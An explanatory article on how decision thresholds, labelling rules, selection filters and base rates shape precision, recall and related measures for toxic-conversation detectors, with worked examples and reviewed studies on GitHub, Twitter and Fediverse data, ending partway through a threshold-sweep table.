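# How thresholds and filters change precision and recall in toxic-conversation detection

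## What a toxicity detector decides and how its errors are counted

A toxicity detector is a program that picks out online exchanges that a platform's moderators may want to review, hide or remove. Platforms use detectors because users write far more than moderators can read. Most detectors are classifiers, statistical models that give each comment or conversation a score. A higher score means that the text is more likely toxic. The platform chooses a cut-off and acts on whatever scores above it. Wherever the cut-off lies, the system will usually flag some harmless conversations and miss some toxic ones. The same number of mistakes can produce a low or high error rate, depending on the total it is divided by.

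### What counts as toxic

The best-known definition of toxicity comes from Perspective API, a free scoring service that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017 and will keep active only until 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* describes a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make somebody leave the conversation. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, a review of 241 papers that used or studied the service, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out that the instructions to human raters required only one of these two conditions. Raters could mark a comment as toxic for rudeness alone, so the model learned a broader definition of toxicity than the published one.

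Other organisations define toxicity differently. When Twitter published the training code of some of its models, it separated toxicity, which covered insults and other marginal content that its rules allowed, from abuse, which broke them. In *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale*, Rahman, Imran and Damevski (2026) counted a conversation between programmers as toxic if its language could make a reasonable contributor feel unwelcome. They did not count harsh criticism of the code itself if it stayed professional.

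Readers disagree about which comments are toxic even when they use the same definition. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues surveyed 17,280 people for *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* and found that LGBTQ+ people, young adults and people who had personally experienced harassment were more likely than others to call a random comment toxic.

A detector is checked against reference labels, the toxic or non-toxic verdicts that a person or program has assigned under a stated definition, because there is no neutral fact to check it against. In the news comments that Yue (2026) analysed in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, a comment is toxic when at least half of its raters say so. Rahman and colleagues had a small language model label their GitHub conversations, and two people then corrected the cases that looked doubtful. Leonidou, Salamanos and colleagues (2026), in *DeTox-Fed*,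 had no human labels for most of their data, so they derived labels by a fixed rule from the scores of another classifier, Detoxify. They acknowledge that a comparison against such labels mainly measures agreement with the labelling scheme. A "false positive" in their tables is a conversation that the detector flagged as toxic but the rule labelled non-toxic, and a human reader might agree with either.

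### Why judge a conversation and not a comment

"Nice work, as always" can be a compliment or a jeer, depending on what came before it. Perspective scored short texts in isolation. Hartmann and colleagues object that identical words therefore got identical scores, no matter who wrote them or who they were aimed at. In *ToxiREX*, Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026) had annotators read Reddit comments within their threads because posts in a conversation often make no sense alone. *Understanding and Predicting Derailment in Toxic Conversations on GitHub* (2025) cites earlier work in which conversational context reduced both false alarms and misses.

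Leonidou and colleagues, who study the Fediverse, a network of independently run social media servers, consider the whole conversation a more realistic unit for moderators than the single post. In this sense, a toxic conversation is a post and its replies that together meet a stated definition of toxicity, even if no one would remove any single comment in it.

Context also introduces errors. Yue ran the language model Claude Haiku 5.5 over 1.25 million news comments and found that it treated the word "you" as a sign of hostility. Among comments that human raters considered harmless, the model flagged 12% of those without a "you" and 51% of those with four or more second-person words. People address each other more often deeper in a thread, so the model's labels showed toxicity rising with depth, while the human labels showed a slight fall. Showing the model the comment that each reply answered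 made this false rise steeper.

### From a score to a flag

The decision threshold is the score above which the system flags a comment. What happens next depends on the software. In the comment software Coral, the writer first gets a warning and can revise the comment. If the new version still scores too high, it is held until a moderator accepts it. The forum software Discourse scores every new post and can automatically flag those above the threshold. Reddit gives its moderators named settings instead of a number. Slashdot's *Reddit Will Now Use an AI Model To Fight Harassment* reports that the "low" setting of Reddit's harassment filter catches the least content with the most accurate results, while the "high" setting catches the most and may be less accurate.

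A detector can also apply several thresholds to the same score. In Stanford's *Precision and Recall Exercise*, a classroom task on hate speech, students choose one threshold for removing a post and another for making the report button more prominent.

Perspective gives each comment a toxicity score between 0 and 1. Jigsaw normalised these scores against a set of comments that was half toxic and half not, so a score of 0.7 does not mean a 70% chance that the comment is toxic. Hartmann and colleagues say no real corpus resembles this mix. They also found that researchers turned the scores into yes-or-no labels at ad hoc cut-offs such as 0.7, often without reporting the choice.

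### Four counts and the measures built on them

A hypothetical platform scores 100,000 conversations a day, of which 2,000 are toxic by its reference labels. At a strict threshold, its classifier catches half of the toxic conversations and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others. Every conversation falls into one of four cells.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 1,000 true positives (TP) | 1,000 false negatives (FN) | 2,000 |
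| Non-toxic | 490 false positives (FP) | 97,510 true negatives (TN) | 98,000 |
| Total | 1,490 | 98,510 | 100,000 |

All the usual measures are ratios of these cells. Precision and recall refer to the toxic class unless a sentence names the other one.

| Measure | Meaning | Formula | Value here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate (b) | share of scored conversations that are toxic | (TP + FN) / (TP + FN + FP + TN) | 2% |
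| Recall (R) | share of toxic conversations that the system flags | TP / (TP + FN) | 50% |
| False positive rate (F) | share of non-toxic conversations that the system flags | FP / (FP + TN) | 0.5% |
| Precision (P) | share of flagged conversations that are toxic | TP / (TP + FP) | 67% |
| F1, toxic class | harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR / (P + R) | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 57% |
| F1, non-toxic class | the same with the two classes exchanged | 2TN / (2TN + FP + FN) | 99% |
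| Macro-F1 | plain average of the two F1 scores | (F1 toxic + F1 non-toxic) / 2 | 78% |

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the lower of the two, and a system with excellent precision but very poor recall cannot have a high F1. Macro-F1 gives the 2,000 toxic conversations as much weight as the 98,000 others, and it can change little even when toxic-class precision changes a lot. The operating point is the pair of recall and false positive rate, here 50% and 0.5%.

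The table omits accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, because it is misleading when toxic conversations are rare. The detector's accuracy here is 98.5%, but a program that never flagged anything would reach 98%. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) warns that when events are rare, a model can be 99% accurate and detect none of them.

Which measure matters depends on who is asking. Precision matters to a moderator working through the 1,490 flags, because a third of them are false alarms. Recall matters to someone under attack in one of the 1,000 conversations the detector missed. For a user who has done nothing wrong, the chance of being flagged is the false positive rate, which is small.

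People often confuse the false positive rate with precision. TSPA, the professional association for trust and safety workers, lists in its library a 2023 blog post by Simon Cross whose summary equates improving precision with reducing the false positive rate. Reducing the false positive rate does improve precision if everything else stays the same, but the two measures have different denominators. In the example, 0.5% of the harmless conversations are flagged, while 33% of the flags are wrong. The same confusion appears in published research. Rahman and colleagues rechecked 200 conversations that their model had called toxic, found 7 that were not, and reported a "false-positive rate" of 3.5% within that group, which is one minus precision in the terms used here. Anyone comparing detectors has to check the denominator, because the same name can refer to different measures.

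### How precision changes while the classifier stays the same

Recall uses only the top row of the first table, and the false positive rate uses only the middle row. Precision uses one column with counts from both rows, so it depends on how many conversations are in each row.

The dependence is easy to write out. Of N scored conversations, bN are toxic, and the system flags a share R of them, which gives bRN correct flags. The other (1 − b)N are not toxic, and the system flags a share F of those, which gives (1 − b)FN false ones. Divide the correct flags by all flags, and N cancels:

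**precision = bR / (bR + (1 − b)F)**

In the example, bR is 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01 and (1 − b)F is 0.98 × 0.005 = 0.0049, so precision is 0.01 / 0.0149, or 67%. *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020) derives precision from the same three quantities using Bayes' theorem. Williams (2020), in *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves*, replaces the base rate with r, the ratio of toxic to non-toxic cases. This gives a simpler formula, with r × R / F correct flags for every false one. Here r is 1/49 and R / F is 100, so there are about two correct flags for every false one.

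Now suppose that on another day, 1,000 of the 100,000 conversations are toxic instead of 2,000. The classifier and its threshold are unchanged, and it still catches half of the toxic conversations and flags 0.5% of the rest. That makes 500 correct flags and 495 false ones. Precision has dropped from 67% to 50%, and a moderator looking only at the queue would wrongly conclude that the classifier had got worse.

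Real base rates differ by much more than a factor of two. Rahman and colleagues ended up with 946 toxic conversations among 124,757 on GitHub, or 0.76%. In the datasets that Yue used, the rates range from 7.6% toxic among news comments to 43.3% hate speech on the social network Gab, though these are shares of single comments and the labels cover partly different things. The next table shows how the invented classifier, with its recall of 50% and false positive rate of 0.5%, would perform at each of these base rates.

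| Base rate taken from | Base rate | Resulting precision |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub conversations | 0.76% | 43% |
| The invented platform | 2% | 67% |
| News comments | 7.6% | 89% |
| Reddit comments labelled for abuse | 16.2% | 95% |
| Gab comments labelled for hate speech | 43.3% | 99% |

This matters most when a precision figure comes from a test set. *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems* (2018) describes the usual procedure, in which researchers keep every example they can find of the rare class and only some of the common one. Precision measured on such a set is too optimistic for live traffic, and recomputing it with the real base rate corrects this. Leonidou and colleagues tested several language models on sets that were half toxic and half not. On conversations from Pleroma, a Fediverse platform, GPT-5.6 Sol reached a precision of about 82%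 with a recall of 63%, which implies a false positive rate of roughly 14%. If that rate and the recall carried over to a platform where 2% of conversations are toxic, precision would be about 8%, or eleven false flags for every correct one. They may not carry over, but a moderator can tell very little from the 82% alone about how many flags would be false on a live platform.

When toxic conversations are as rare as they are on GitHub, testing a detector on a few hundred harmless ones is not enough to establish that its precision is high, even if it flags none of them. Rahman and colleagues tested Nemotron-3-Super, a language model with 120 billion parameters, on 898 GitHub conversations that people had labelled. It flagged 101 of the 202 toxic conversations and none of the other 696, which is a precision of 100%. But a model with a true false positive rate of 0.43% would also flag none of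 696 harmless conversations about one time in twenty. At GitHub's real base rate, that false positive rate and a recall of 50% would mean a precision of 47%.

### Three things people can move

Raising the decision threshold moves some conversations, both toxic and non-toxic, from the flagged column to the unflagged one. This changes the operating point but not the base rate, because the example still has 2,000 toxic and 98,000 non-toxic conversations.

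Moderators can also change the tolerance threshold, which is how toxic something must be before it counts as toxic. Moving it changes the reference labels. If the invented platform decides that mild insults are acceptable, some of its 2,000 toxic conversations are relabeled as non-toxic. The system may still raise the same 1,490 flags, but some that were correct are now false, so precision falls.

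The selection filter is the rule that decides which conversations the classifier scores, such as a minimum number of posts. It changes the population, so the total of 100,000 changes and all four cells can shrink at once, usually by different proportions. Researchers also apply such filters when they build datasets. The Gab collection has a base rate of 43.3% partly because researchers used hate keywords to search for conversations, and Schouten and colleagues kept only the roughly 10% of Reddit sub-threads that a language model had marked as toxic.

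These are easy to mix up because people call more than one of them "the threshold". In Discourse, a cut-off on a toxicity score raises a flag. Leonidou and colleagues also use a cut-off on a toxicity score, 0.5 by default, but theirs helps determine the reference labels used to test the classifier. They label a conversation toxic if its first post reaches the cut-off or if enough of its replies do. They vary the cut-off from 0.4 to 0.8 and describe this as varying the moderator's tolerance. Because they train the classifier on the same kind of labels that they test it against, each new tolerance setting changes both the classifier and the reference labels.

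## From comment scores to a verdict on the whole conversation

A platform can judge a whole conversation by using a fixed rule to combine the scores of its comments. It can also give the full text to one model, or classify the conversation from features such as who took part, who replied to whom and how the mood changed.

### Combining comment scores by a rule

In *User Engagement and the Toxicity of Tweets*, Salehabadi, Groggel and colleagues (2022) counted a Twitter conversation as toxic if it contained at least one toxic tweet. Saveski, Roy and Roy (2021), in *The Structure of Toxic Conversations on Twitter*, measured the share of toxic tweets instead, which doesn't by itself classify a conversation as toxic or non-toxic. In *Persistent interaction patterns across social media platforms and over time*, Avalle, Di Marco and colleagues (2024) called a long thread toxic if its share of toxic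 comments was at least one standard deviation above the mean for its dataset. The same thread could therefore be toxic in their Reddit science data, where 1% of comments are toxic, but non-toxic in their data from the fringe site Voat, where up to 19% are.

The rule of Leonidou and colleagues treats the first post, or root, differently from the replies:

**toxic if root score ≥ τ, or if (toxic replies ≥ n and toxic replies / all replies ≥ f)**

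A reply counts as toxic if its score is at least τ. The defaults are τ = 0.5, n = 1 and f = 0.01. Here is an invented thread that begins with a complaint about a late bus.

| Post | Score | Reaches 0.5? |
|---|---|---|
| Root | 0.12 | no |
| Reply 1 | 0.08 | no |
| Reply 2 | 0.55 | yes |
| Reply 3 | 0.31 | no |
| Reply 4 | 0.04 | no |

The root scores below τ, so the verdict depends on the replies. One of the four replies is toxic, which satisfies n = 1, and 25% is far above f, so the conversation is toxic. Raising either n to 2 or f to 0.3 would make it non-toxic. The rule also discards most of the information in the scores, because a reply at 0.55 counts as much as one at 0.99, while a thread in which every post scores 0.49 is non-toxic.

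With these defaults, the fraction f matters only in threads with more than 100 replies. In shorter threads, a single toxic reply makes up at least 1% of the replies, so the default rule labels the conversation toxic if any post is toxic.

### How the verdict depends on length

Suppose each post independently has a 5% chance of counting as toxic. The probability that a conversation of k posts contains no toxic post is then 0.95^k, so an "any toxic post" rule labels the conversation toxic with probability 1 − 0.95^k. The table gives the probability of a toxic label for three per-post rates.

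| Posts in the conversation | 1% per post | 5% per post | 12% per post |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 10% | 23% |
| 5 | 5% | 23% | 48% |
| 10 | 10% | 40% | 73% |
| 50 | 39% | 92% | over 99% |

The 12% rate comes from *Toxicity in the Decentralized Web and the Potential for Model Sharing*, in which Bin Zia, Raman and colleagues (2022) ran Perspective on 9.9 million posts from the 30 largest Pleroma servers and found that 12.15% scored above 0.5. The rate was 80.7% on an adult-themed server, between 7% and 23% on most others, and below 3% on three. A ten-post conversation would come out as toxic 20% of the time at a rate of 2.2%, which one of those three servers had, and 93% of the time at a rate of 23%.

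Salehabadi and colleagues found the same growth on Twitter, where they classified 11% of tweets but 23% of the 85,389 conversations as toxic, although about four in five conversations had only two tweets. Their counts imply that roughly 20% of the two-tweet conversations contained a toxic tweet, compared with 36% of the longer ones. They suggest that a longer conversation has more chances to include a toxic tweet, and that a toxic tweet may draw more people in. Their rule for classifying conversations cannot distinguish between these two explanations.

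Real posts are not independent. In Twitter conversations around news outlets, Saveski and colleagues found that a reply was toxic 30% of the time after a toxic tweet and 18% of the time after a non-toxic one. On GitHub, 53% of the 202 toxic conversations in *Understanding and Predicting Derailment in Toxic Conversations on GitHub* had more than one toxic comment. This clustering concentrates toxic posts in fewer conversations, so the table overstates the growth, though perhaps not by much. In a simple chain of ten tweets with the two Twitter rates, 87% of conversations would contain a toxic tweet, compared with 90% if the overall rate were the same but there were no clustering.

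Long threads may also really be more toxic than short ones. Avalle and colleagues analysed about 500 million comments from eight platforms and found that the share of toxic comments rose with thread size in almost every dataset. Having more comments does not by itself raise the share, and the rise almost always disappeared when they shuffled the toxicity labels at random. But the size of such an effect depends heavily on who or what labels the comments. In the news comments that Yue studied, toxicity rose 12.7 times as steeply with thread length when Claude Haiku labelled them as when human raters did.

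The same arithmetic applies to a classifier's mistakes. Under an "any toxic post" rule, a classifier that wrongly flags only 1% of harmless posts will flag 10% of harmless ten-post conversations and 39% of harmless fifty-post ones. The rule also raises recall. If the classifier catches each toxic post only half the time, a conversation with three toxic posts still has an 88% chance of being flagged.

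Requiring at least two posts to be flagged as toxic lowers both the false positive rate and recall. The false positive rate falls to about 0.4% for ten-post conversations and 9% for fifty-post ones. The chance of catching the conversation with three toxic posts falls to 50%, and the rule will usually miss a conversation with a single vicious reply.

### Reading the whole text at once

A model that reads the entire conversation needs no counting rule. Rahman and colleagues labelled each of their GitHub conversations this way, with a single call to Ministral, a 14-billion-parameter language model. Ministral returned a verdict and eight scores for features of the tone, such as escalation and dismissiveness. A second, much simpler model used these scores to pick out the doubtful cases for human review.

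On 5,000 of the remaining conversations, Ministral's F1 for the toxic class was 97%. ToxiShield, which uses the older language model BERT to detect toxicity in software developers' discussions, scored 15% because it often flagged isolated expressions of frustration regardless of the surrounding discussion. The comparison favors Ministral because the second model had already removed the conversations Ministral was likely to misclassify. Even so, ToxiShield's false alarms are what one would expect from a system that reacts to single remarks.

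Conversation length is also less strongly linked to toxicity in these labels. The toxic conversations had a median of 4 comments, and the others had a median of 3. In the older set, which had 202 toxic conversations, the medians were 11 and 6, but moderators had locked most of the toxic ones as too heated, so they were hardly typical. GitHub differs from Twitter in many other ways, so the weak link to length cannot be attributed to the labelling method alone.

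### Structure, participants and sentiment

Saveski and colleagues found that toxic conversations on Twitter also tended to have larger, wider and deeper reply trees, and that fewer of their participants followed each other. But structure alone is a weak signal. A model given the structure of the first ten replies predicted whether the rest of the conversation would be more toxic than usual with 60% to 62% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding features of the language improved the predictions. *Predicting Hateful Discussions on Reddit using Graph Transformer Networks and Communal Context* (2023) describes a model that combines structure and language from the start, with a language model that encodes each comment and a second network that passes this information along the reply links.

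DeTox-Fed, Leonidou and colleagues' system, relies mostly on information other than the words in a conversation. It represents each conversation as a point in a network and links two conversations if the same people took part in both, discarding links that are no stronger than chance would produce. It describes each conversation with 401 numbers, most of which capture the shape of the reply tree. The rest cover the participants' activity, the sentiment of the posts and how it changed, the number of posts and participants, and the typical delay between replies. A graph neural network then combines each conversation's numbers with those of its neighbours to predict whether the conversation is toxic.

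The training is federated. Each server trains the model on its own conversations and sends only the updated parameters to a coordinator, which averages them and sends the result back. This suits the Fediverse, where no single company holds all the data, though Leonidou and colleagues acknowledge that the method gives no formal privacy guarantee.

They tested the system on two collections:

- **Pleroma:** 1.38 million conversations with 3.1 million posts, from the data that Bin Zia and colleagues had gathered up to January 2021.
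- **Mastodon,** another microblogging network in the Fediverse: 205,453 conversations with 299,388 posts from 20 servers. Leonidou and colleagues searched for keywords about the 2024 US presidential election and the war in Ukraine because they expected toxic conversations there.

These averages of 2.2 and 1.5 posts per conversation mean that most conversations were very short. The main experiments used only conversations above a minimum length.

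DeTox-Fed reached a macro-F1 of about 70% on Pleroma and 75% on Mastodon, measured against the labels that the rule derived from Detoxify's scores. On Pleroma, adding sentiment to the reply tree and the participants' activity raised recall for toxic conversations from 52% to 73% and slightly improved precision.

The system may partly be measuring conversation length. Long conversations are more likely to be labelled toxic under the default rule, so a model could score fairly well just by flagging them. Removing the number of posts and the other simple statistics made almost no difference to the results, but some of the reply-tree features are sums over all posts and could carry the same information.

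### Why GraphNLI's 90% is partly circular

The closest competitor is GraphNLI, which *Decentralised Moderation for Interoperable Social Networks* (Agarwal, Raman and colleagues, 2024) adapted to detect toxicity. It scores one post at a time, using a few others from the same conversation as context. These are selected by random walks that tend towards the root, because toxic posts on Pleroma were more common near the top of a thread.

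Agarwal and colleagues trained GraphNLI to reproduce Perspective's scores and reported a macro-F1 of 98%, against 46% for a BERT model that saw only the post itself. This gap is hard to interpret. The BERT model's accuracy of 84.9% and macro-F1 of 45.9% are exactly what a program that never flagged anything would get if 15.1% of posts were toxic. GraphNLI's macro-F1 is higher than its accuracy of 97.4%, which is impossible if both figures describe the same toxic or non-toxic verdicts.

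Leonidou and colleagues retrained GraphNLI on Detoxify's verdicts and used their rule to turn its post-level predictions into verdicts on conversations. GraphNLI reached a macro-F1 of 90% on Pleroma and 92% on Mastodon, far above DeTox-Fed. But they had produced the reference labels by applying the same rule to Detoxify's verdicts. GraphNLI matched Detoxify on individual posts with a macro-F1 of 93% to 94%, so its conversation verdicts were bound to agree with Detoxify's most of the time. If Detoxify mistook friendly swearing for abuse, GraphNLI was marked correct for making the same mistake. Leonidou and colleagues acknowledge that the high agreement is expected, and they ran a second comparison with labels from a different source.

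Leonidou and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol read whole conversations and label each one toxic or non-toxic, without seeing Detoxify's scores or the rule. They chose it after comparing it with Claude and Gemini on 500 Mastodon conversations, which three of them had labelled independently, settling disagreements by majority vote. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with the human labels most often, but they do not report how often, and they did no such check on Pleroma. The GPT labels are independent of Detoxify, which removes the circularity, but nobody knows how closely they match what moderators would decide.

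### Recalibrating the rule

GraphNLI with the default rule flagged far too many conversations when compared with the GPT labels. Without retraining the model, Leonidou and colleagues then searched for the values of τ, n and f that gave the highest macro-F1 on a calibration set of 700 Pleroma conversations and another of 300 Mastodon conversations. They tested the chosen values on a further 300 Pleroma and 200 Mastodon conversations. The GPT labels stayed fixed throughout, so τ worked here as a decision threshold.

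| Data | Method | Precision | Recall | False positive rate | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleroma | GraphNLI, default rule | 61% | 97% | 61% | 65% |
| Pleroma | GraphNLI, recalibrated rule | 77% | 70% | 21% | 75% |
| Pleroma | DeTox-Fed | 66% | 68% | 27% | 70% |
| Mastodon | GraphNLI, default rule | 53% | 80% | 35% | 69% |
| Mastodon | GraphNLI, recalibrated rule | 65% | 66% | 18% | 74% |
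| Mastodon | DeTox-Fed | 75% | 71% | 15% | 78% |

Leonidou and colleagues do not list the false positive rates, but they can be calculated from the other three columns. The default rule's rate on Pleroma is 61%, even though the model copies Detoxify well. All of GraphNLI's test conversations had at least ten posts, and a 9% chance of a flag per post is enough to produce that rate in a ten-post conversation. GPT may also have judged many threads acceptable overall despite one rude reply, while the default rule flags a thread for a single toxic post.

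Half of the 300 Pleroma test conversations were toxic. Recalibration cut false alarms among the other half from about 92 to 32 but raised missed toxic conversations from about 5 to 44. Macro-F1 rose by ten points, but a moderator using the system as a first filter might well prefer the default rule if they would rather read 60 extra threads than miss 39 toxic ones. The search could change all three values at once, so it is unclear whether a higher τ or a stricter count had the larger effect.

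DeTox-Fed, which Leonidou and colleagues trained directly on the GPT labels, did worse than the recalibrated GraphNLI on Pleroma and better on Mastodon. The precision figures are not quite comparable, because the published results imply that the test sets had different shares of toxic conversations: about 43% for DeTox-Fed and 50% for GraphNLI on Pleroma, and about 39% and 33% on Mastodon. Recall divided by the false positive rate does not depend on this share, and it gives the same ranking. On Pleroma, the ratio was 2.5 for DeTox-Fed and 3.3 for the recalibrated GraphNLI; on Mastodon, it was 4.7 and 3.7.

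## Moving the decision threshold

When Leonidou and colleagues recalibrated GraphNLI's rule, they changed three values at once, and false alarms fell while misses rose. This tradeoff is easier to follow when only one threshold changes and the test conversations, their scores and their reference labels stay the same.

In an invented example, a system scores four toxic conversations at 0.97, 0.84, 0.72 and 0.41, and four harmless ones at 0.91, 0.60, 0.33 and 0.20. As the threshold rises past each conversation's score, the system stops flagging that conversation. This turns a true positive into a false negative if the conversation is toxic, or a false positive into a true negative if it is harmless.

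| Threshold | TP | FP | FN | TN | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 50% |
| 0.25 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 100% | 57% |
| 0.35 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 100% | 67% |
| 0.50 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 75% | 60% |
| 0.65 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 75% | 75% |
| 0.80 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 50% | 67% |
| 0.90 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 25% | 50% |
| 0.95 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 25% | 100% |

As the threshold rises, recall can only fall or stay level. Its denominator is the number of toxic conversations, which the threshold does not affect, and a higher threshold can only remove true positives from the numerator. The false positive rate falls or stays level for the same reason. Precision can rise or fall because its denominator is the number of flags, which also changes with the threshold, according to *Precision-Recall*, a help page for the widely used machine-learning library scikit-learn. When the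 system flags everything, precision equals the base rate, which is the share of conversations that are toxic. It then moves up and down as the threshold rises.

### When precision dips

According to a quiz in Google's machine-learning course, raising the threshold will "probably increase" precision, but not "definitely increase" it. Precision drops when the removed flags are correct more often than the remaining ones. In the table, this happens whenever the threshold rises past a toxic conversation while a harmless one still scores above it.

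*Classification Under Strategic Self-Selection* (2024), a paper about firms that screen applicants, proves that precision rises steadily with the threshold if and only if, at every threshold, the cases just at it are no more likely to be positive than the cases above it are on average. This is a weaker requirement than calibration in the usual sense, where a score of 0.7 has to mean a 70% chance. It can hold even if some higher scores correspond to a lower chance of being positive than some lower scores.

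Real detectors can fail this condition in two ways. Near the top of the scale few flags remain, so one harmless conversation with a very high score can lower precision sharply. A detector may also have a systematic weakness. If it scores friendly swearing higher than veiled threats, a stricter threshold will discard the threats before the swearing.

### What the extra flags cost

We can call the invented platform's threshold strict. We can also assume that a lenient threshold on the same classifier catches 80% of the 2,000 toxic conversations with a false positive rate of 5%, and that a middle threshold lies between these two.

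| Threshold | Recall | False positive rate | Correct flags | False flags | Precision | Correct among flags added since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 50% | 0.5% | 1,000 | 490 | 67% | |
| Middle | 70% | 2% | 1,400 | 1,960 | 42% | 21% |
| Lenient | 80% | 5% | 1,600 | 4,900 | 25% | 6% |

Going straight from strict to lenient adds 5,010 flags, of which 600 are correct. That is 12%, the marginal precision of the move. It has the same form as the formula for ordinary precision, with the changes in recall and false positive rate (ΔR and ΔF) in place of their levels:

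**marginal precision = bΔR / (bΔR + (1 − b)ΔF)**

Here bΔR is 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.006 and (1 − b)ΔF is 0.98 × 0.045 = 0.0441. The result is 0.006 / (0.006 + 0.0441), or 12%.

This figure is more useful than the overall 25% for deciding whether to lower the threshold, because the platform gets the 1,490 strict flags either way and the decision only affects the other 5,010. At 25% precision, moderators read about four conversations on average for each toxic one they find. They read more than eight for each of the 600 additional toxic conversations, and almost sixteen for each of the last 200, beyond the middle threshold. If the system hides flagged conversations automatically, the lenient threshold hides 4,410 more harmless ones to catch those 600. Whether that is worth it depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

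Overall precision stays high long after most new flags are wrong, because it is a weighted average that includes the more accurate flags from higher thresholds. This averaging also explains the dips, since lowering the threshold raises overall precision again whenever the new flags are more precise than the existing ones.

*The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves* (Davis and Goadrich, 2006) defines "local skew" as the number of extra false positives for each extra true positive, which here is 4,410 / 600 = 7.35. Marginal precision is 1 / (1 + local skew).

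### Two ways to draw the trade-off

A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall, with one point for each threshold. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false positive rate. A perfect classifier reaches the upper right corner of the precision-recall plot and the upper left corner of the ROC plot.

The invented platform's classifier looks much better on the ROC curve than on the precision-recall curve. On the ROC curve, all three thresholds lie in the leftmost twentieth of the plot, where recall already reaches 80%, and most people would call that a good classifier. On the precision-recall curve, precision falls from 67% to 25% across the same three thresholds. The false positive rate rises by 4.5 percentage points, which is barely visible on the ROC plot's horizontal axis, but with 98,000 harmless conversations it means 4,410 more false flags.

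The curves also have different baselines. A classifier that scores at random produces a diagonal ROC curve with an area of 0.5, whatever the base rate. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) explain in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* that random scoring gives a flat line on the precision-recall plot at the base rate, which is 2% here. A precision of 25% is therefore poor for a moderator's queue but more than twelve times what random scoring would achieve.

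For a given test set, the ROC and precision-recall curves contain the same information. Davis and Goadrich proved that each point on one corresponds to a point on the other, as long as recall is above zero. They also proved that if one classifier's curve is at least as high as another's everywhere in one plot, the same is true in the other plot. They warn against joining distant points on a precision-recall plot with a straight line. Halfway between the strict and lenient points, at a recall of 65%, the line would give a precision of 46%. A platform that kept all its strict flags and added a random half of the 5,010 extra lenient ones would get a precision of 33%.

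Although ROC and precision-recall curves correspond, the classifier with the larger area under one can have the smaller area under the other. In an example by Davis and Goadrich with 20 positive and 2,000 negative cases, one classifier had a smaller ROC area than the other, 0.813 against 0.875, but a far larger precision-recall area, 0.514 against 0.038. It ranked more than half of the positives at the very top, so a moderator who can read only the top of the list would prefer it.

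Researchers disagree about whether ROC curves are misleading when positives are rare. Davis and Goadrich thought that the curves can be too optimistic in this case, and Saito and Rehmsmeier argued that readers draw the wrong conclusions from them. Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, reply that the ROC curve is not inflated. It describes the classifier independently of the base rate, while the precision-recall curve depends on the base rate of the particular dataset. In an example from *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), the area under the ROC curve is 0.934 at base rates of both 50% and 5%, but average precision, a common summary of the precision-recall curve, falls from 0.918 to 0.463.

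Richardson and colleagues are right about the arithmetic, and their point matters for comparing detectors tested on different datasets. But a platform that wants to know what share of its flagged conversations will be toxic needs precision at its own base rate. It can calculate this by putting that base rate and each point on a published ROC curve into the formula for precision. Williams shows how to adjust a precision-recall curve for a different base rate. Richardson and colleagues also suggest measuring the ROC area only up to a false positive rate of 10% when the top of the ranking matters most. That limit is still far too high for the invented platform, where it would allow 9,800 false flags a day.

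McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, show that the ROC area weights all false positives equally, while the precision-recall area divides the false positive rate at each threshold by the share of all cases flagged there. The invented platform flags 1.5% of conversations at the strict threshold and 6.5% at the lenient one, so the same change in the false positive rate counts more than four times as much at the strict threshold. The precision-recall area therefore suits a platform that will act only on high scores, but not one that wants to miss as little toxicity as possible, even if toxicity is rare.

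In simulations by McDermott and colleagues with two groups, whose base rates were 5% and 1%, choosing models by their precision-recall area mainly improved results for the 5% group. A platform with some highly toxic communities and many quiet ones could therefore end up with a detector tuned to the toxic ones. Neither area gives the number of false alarms at the threshold in use, as *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026) points out for software that looks for early cancer in the oesophagus.

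### A threshold sweep on GitHub

*Toxicity Ahead* (Imran, Zita and colleagues, 2025) reports results at four thresholds for 159 GitHub conversations that turned toxic and 207 that did not. The study used two language models, Qwen 2.5 (32 billion parameters) and Llama 3.3 (70 billion). Each model read only the comments before the first toxic one, so its task was to forecast toxicity. It summarised how the participants were treating each other, leaving out the technical content, and then used only that summary to estimate the probability that the conversation would become toxic, which served as the score.

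The researchers compared an older prompt, which contained sample summaries, with their own, which led the model through the analysis step by step. They also ran CRAFT, a neural network from 2019. Each cell gives precision, then recall.

| Model and prompt | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRAFT | 41.9% / 93.7% | 42.5% / 91.2% | 58.5% / 52.2% | 76.4% / 34.6% |
| Qwen, older prompt | 44.0% / 100% | 98.0% / 60.4% | 100% / 25.8% | 100% / 16.4% |
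| Qwen, stepwise prompt | 44.3% / 100% | 94.5% / 86.2% | 98.7% / 47.8% | 98.1% / 32.7% |
| Llama, older prompt | 75.0% / 98.1% | 91.3% / 72.3% | 92.9% / 57.2% | 98.3% / 35.8% |
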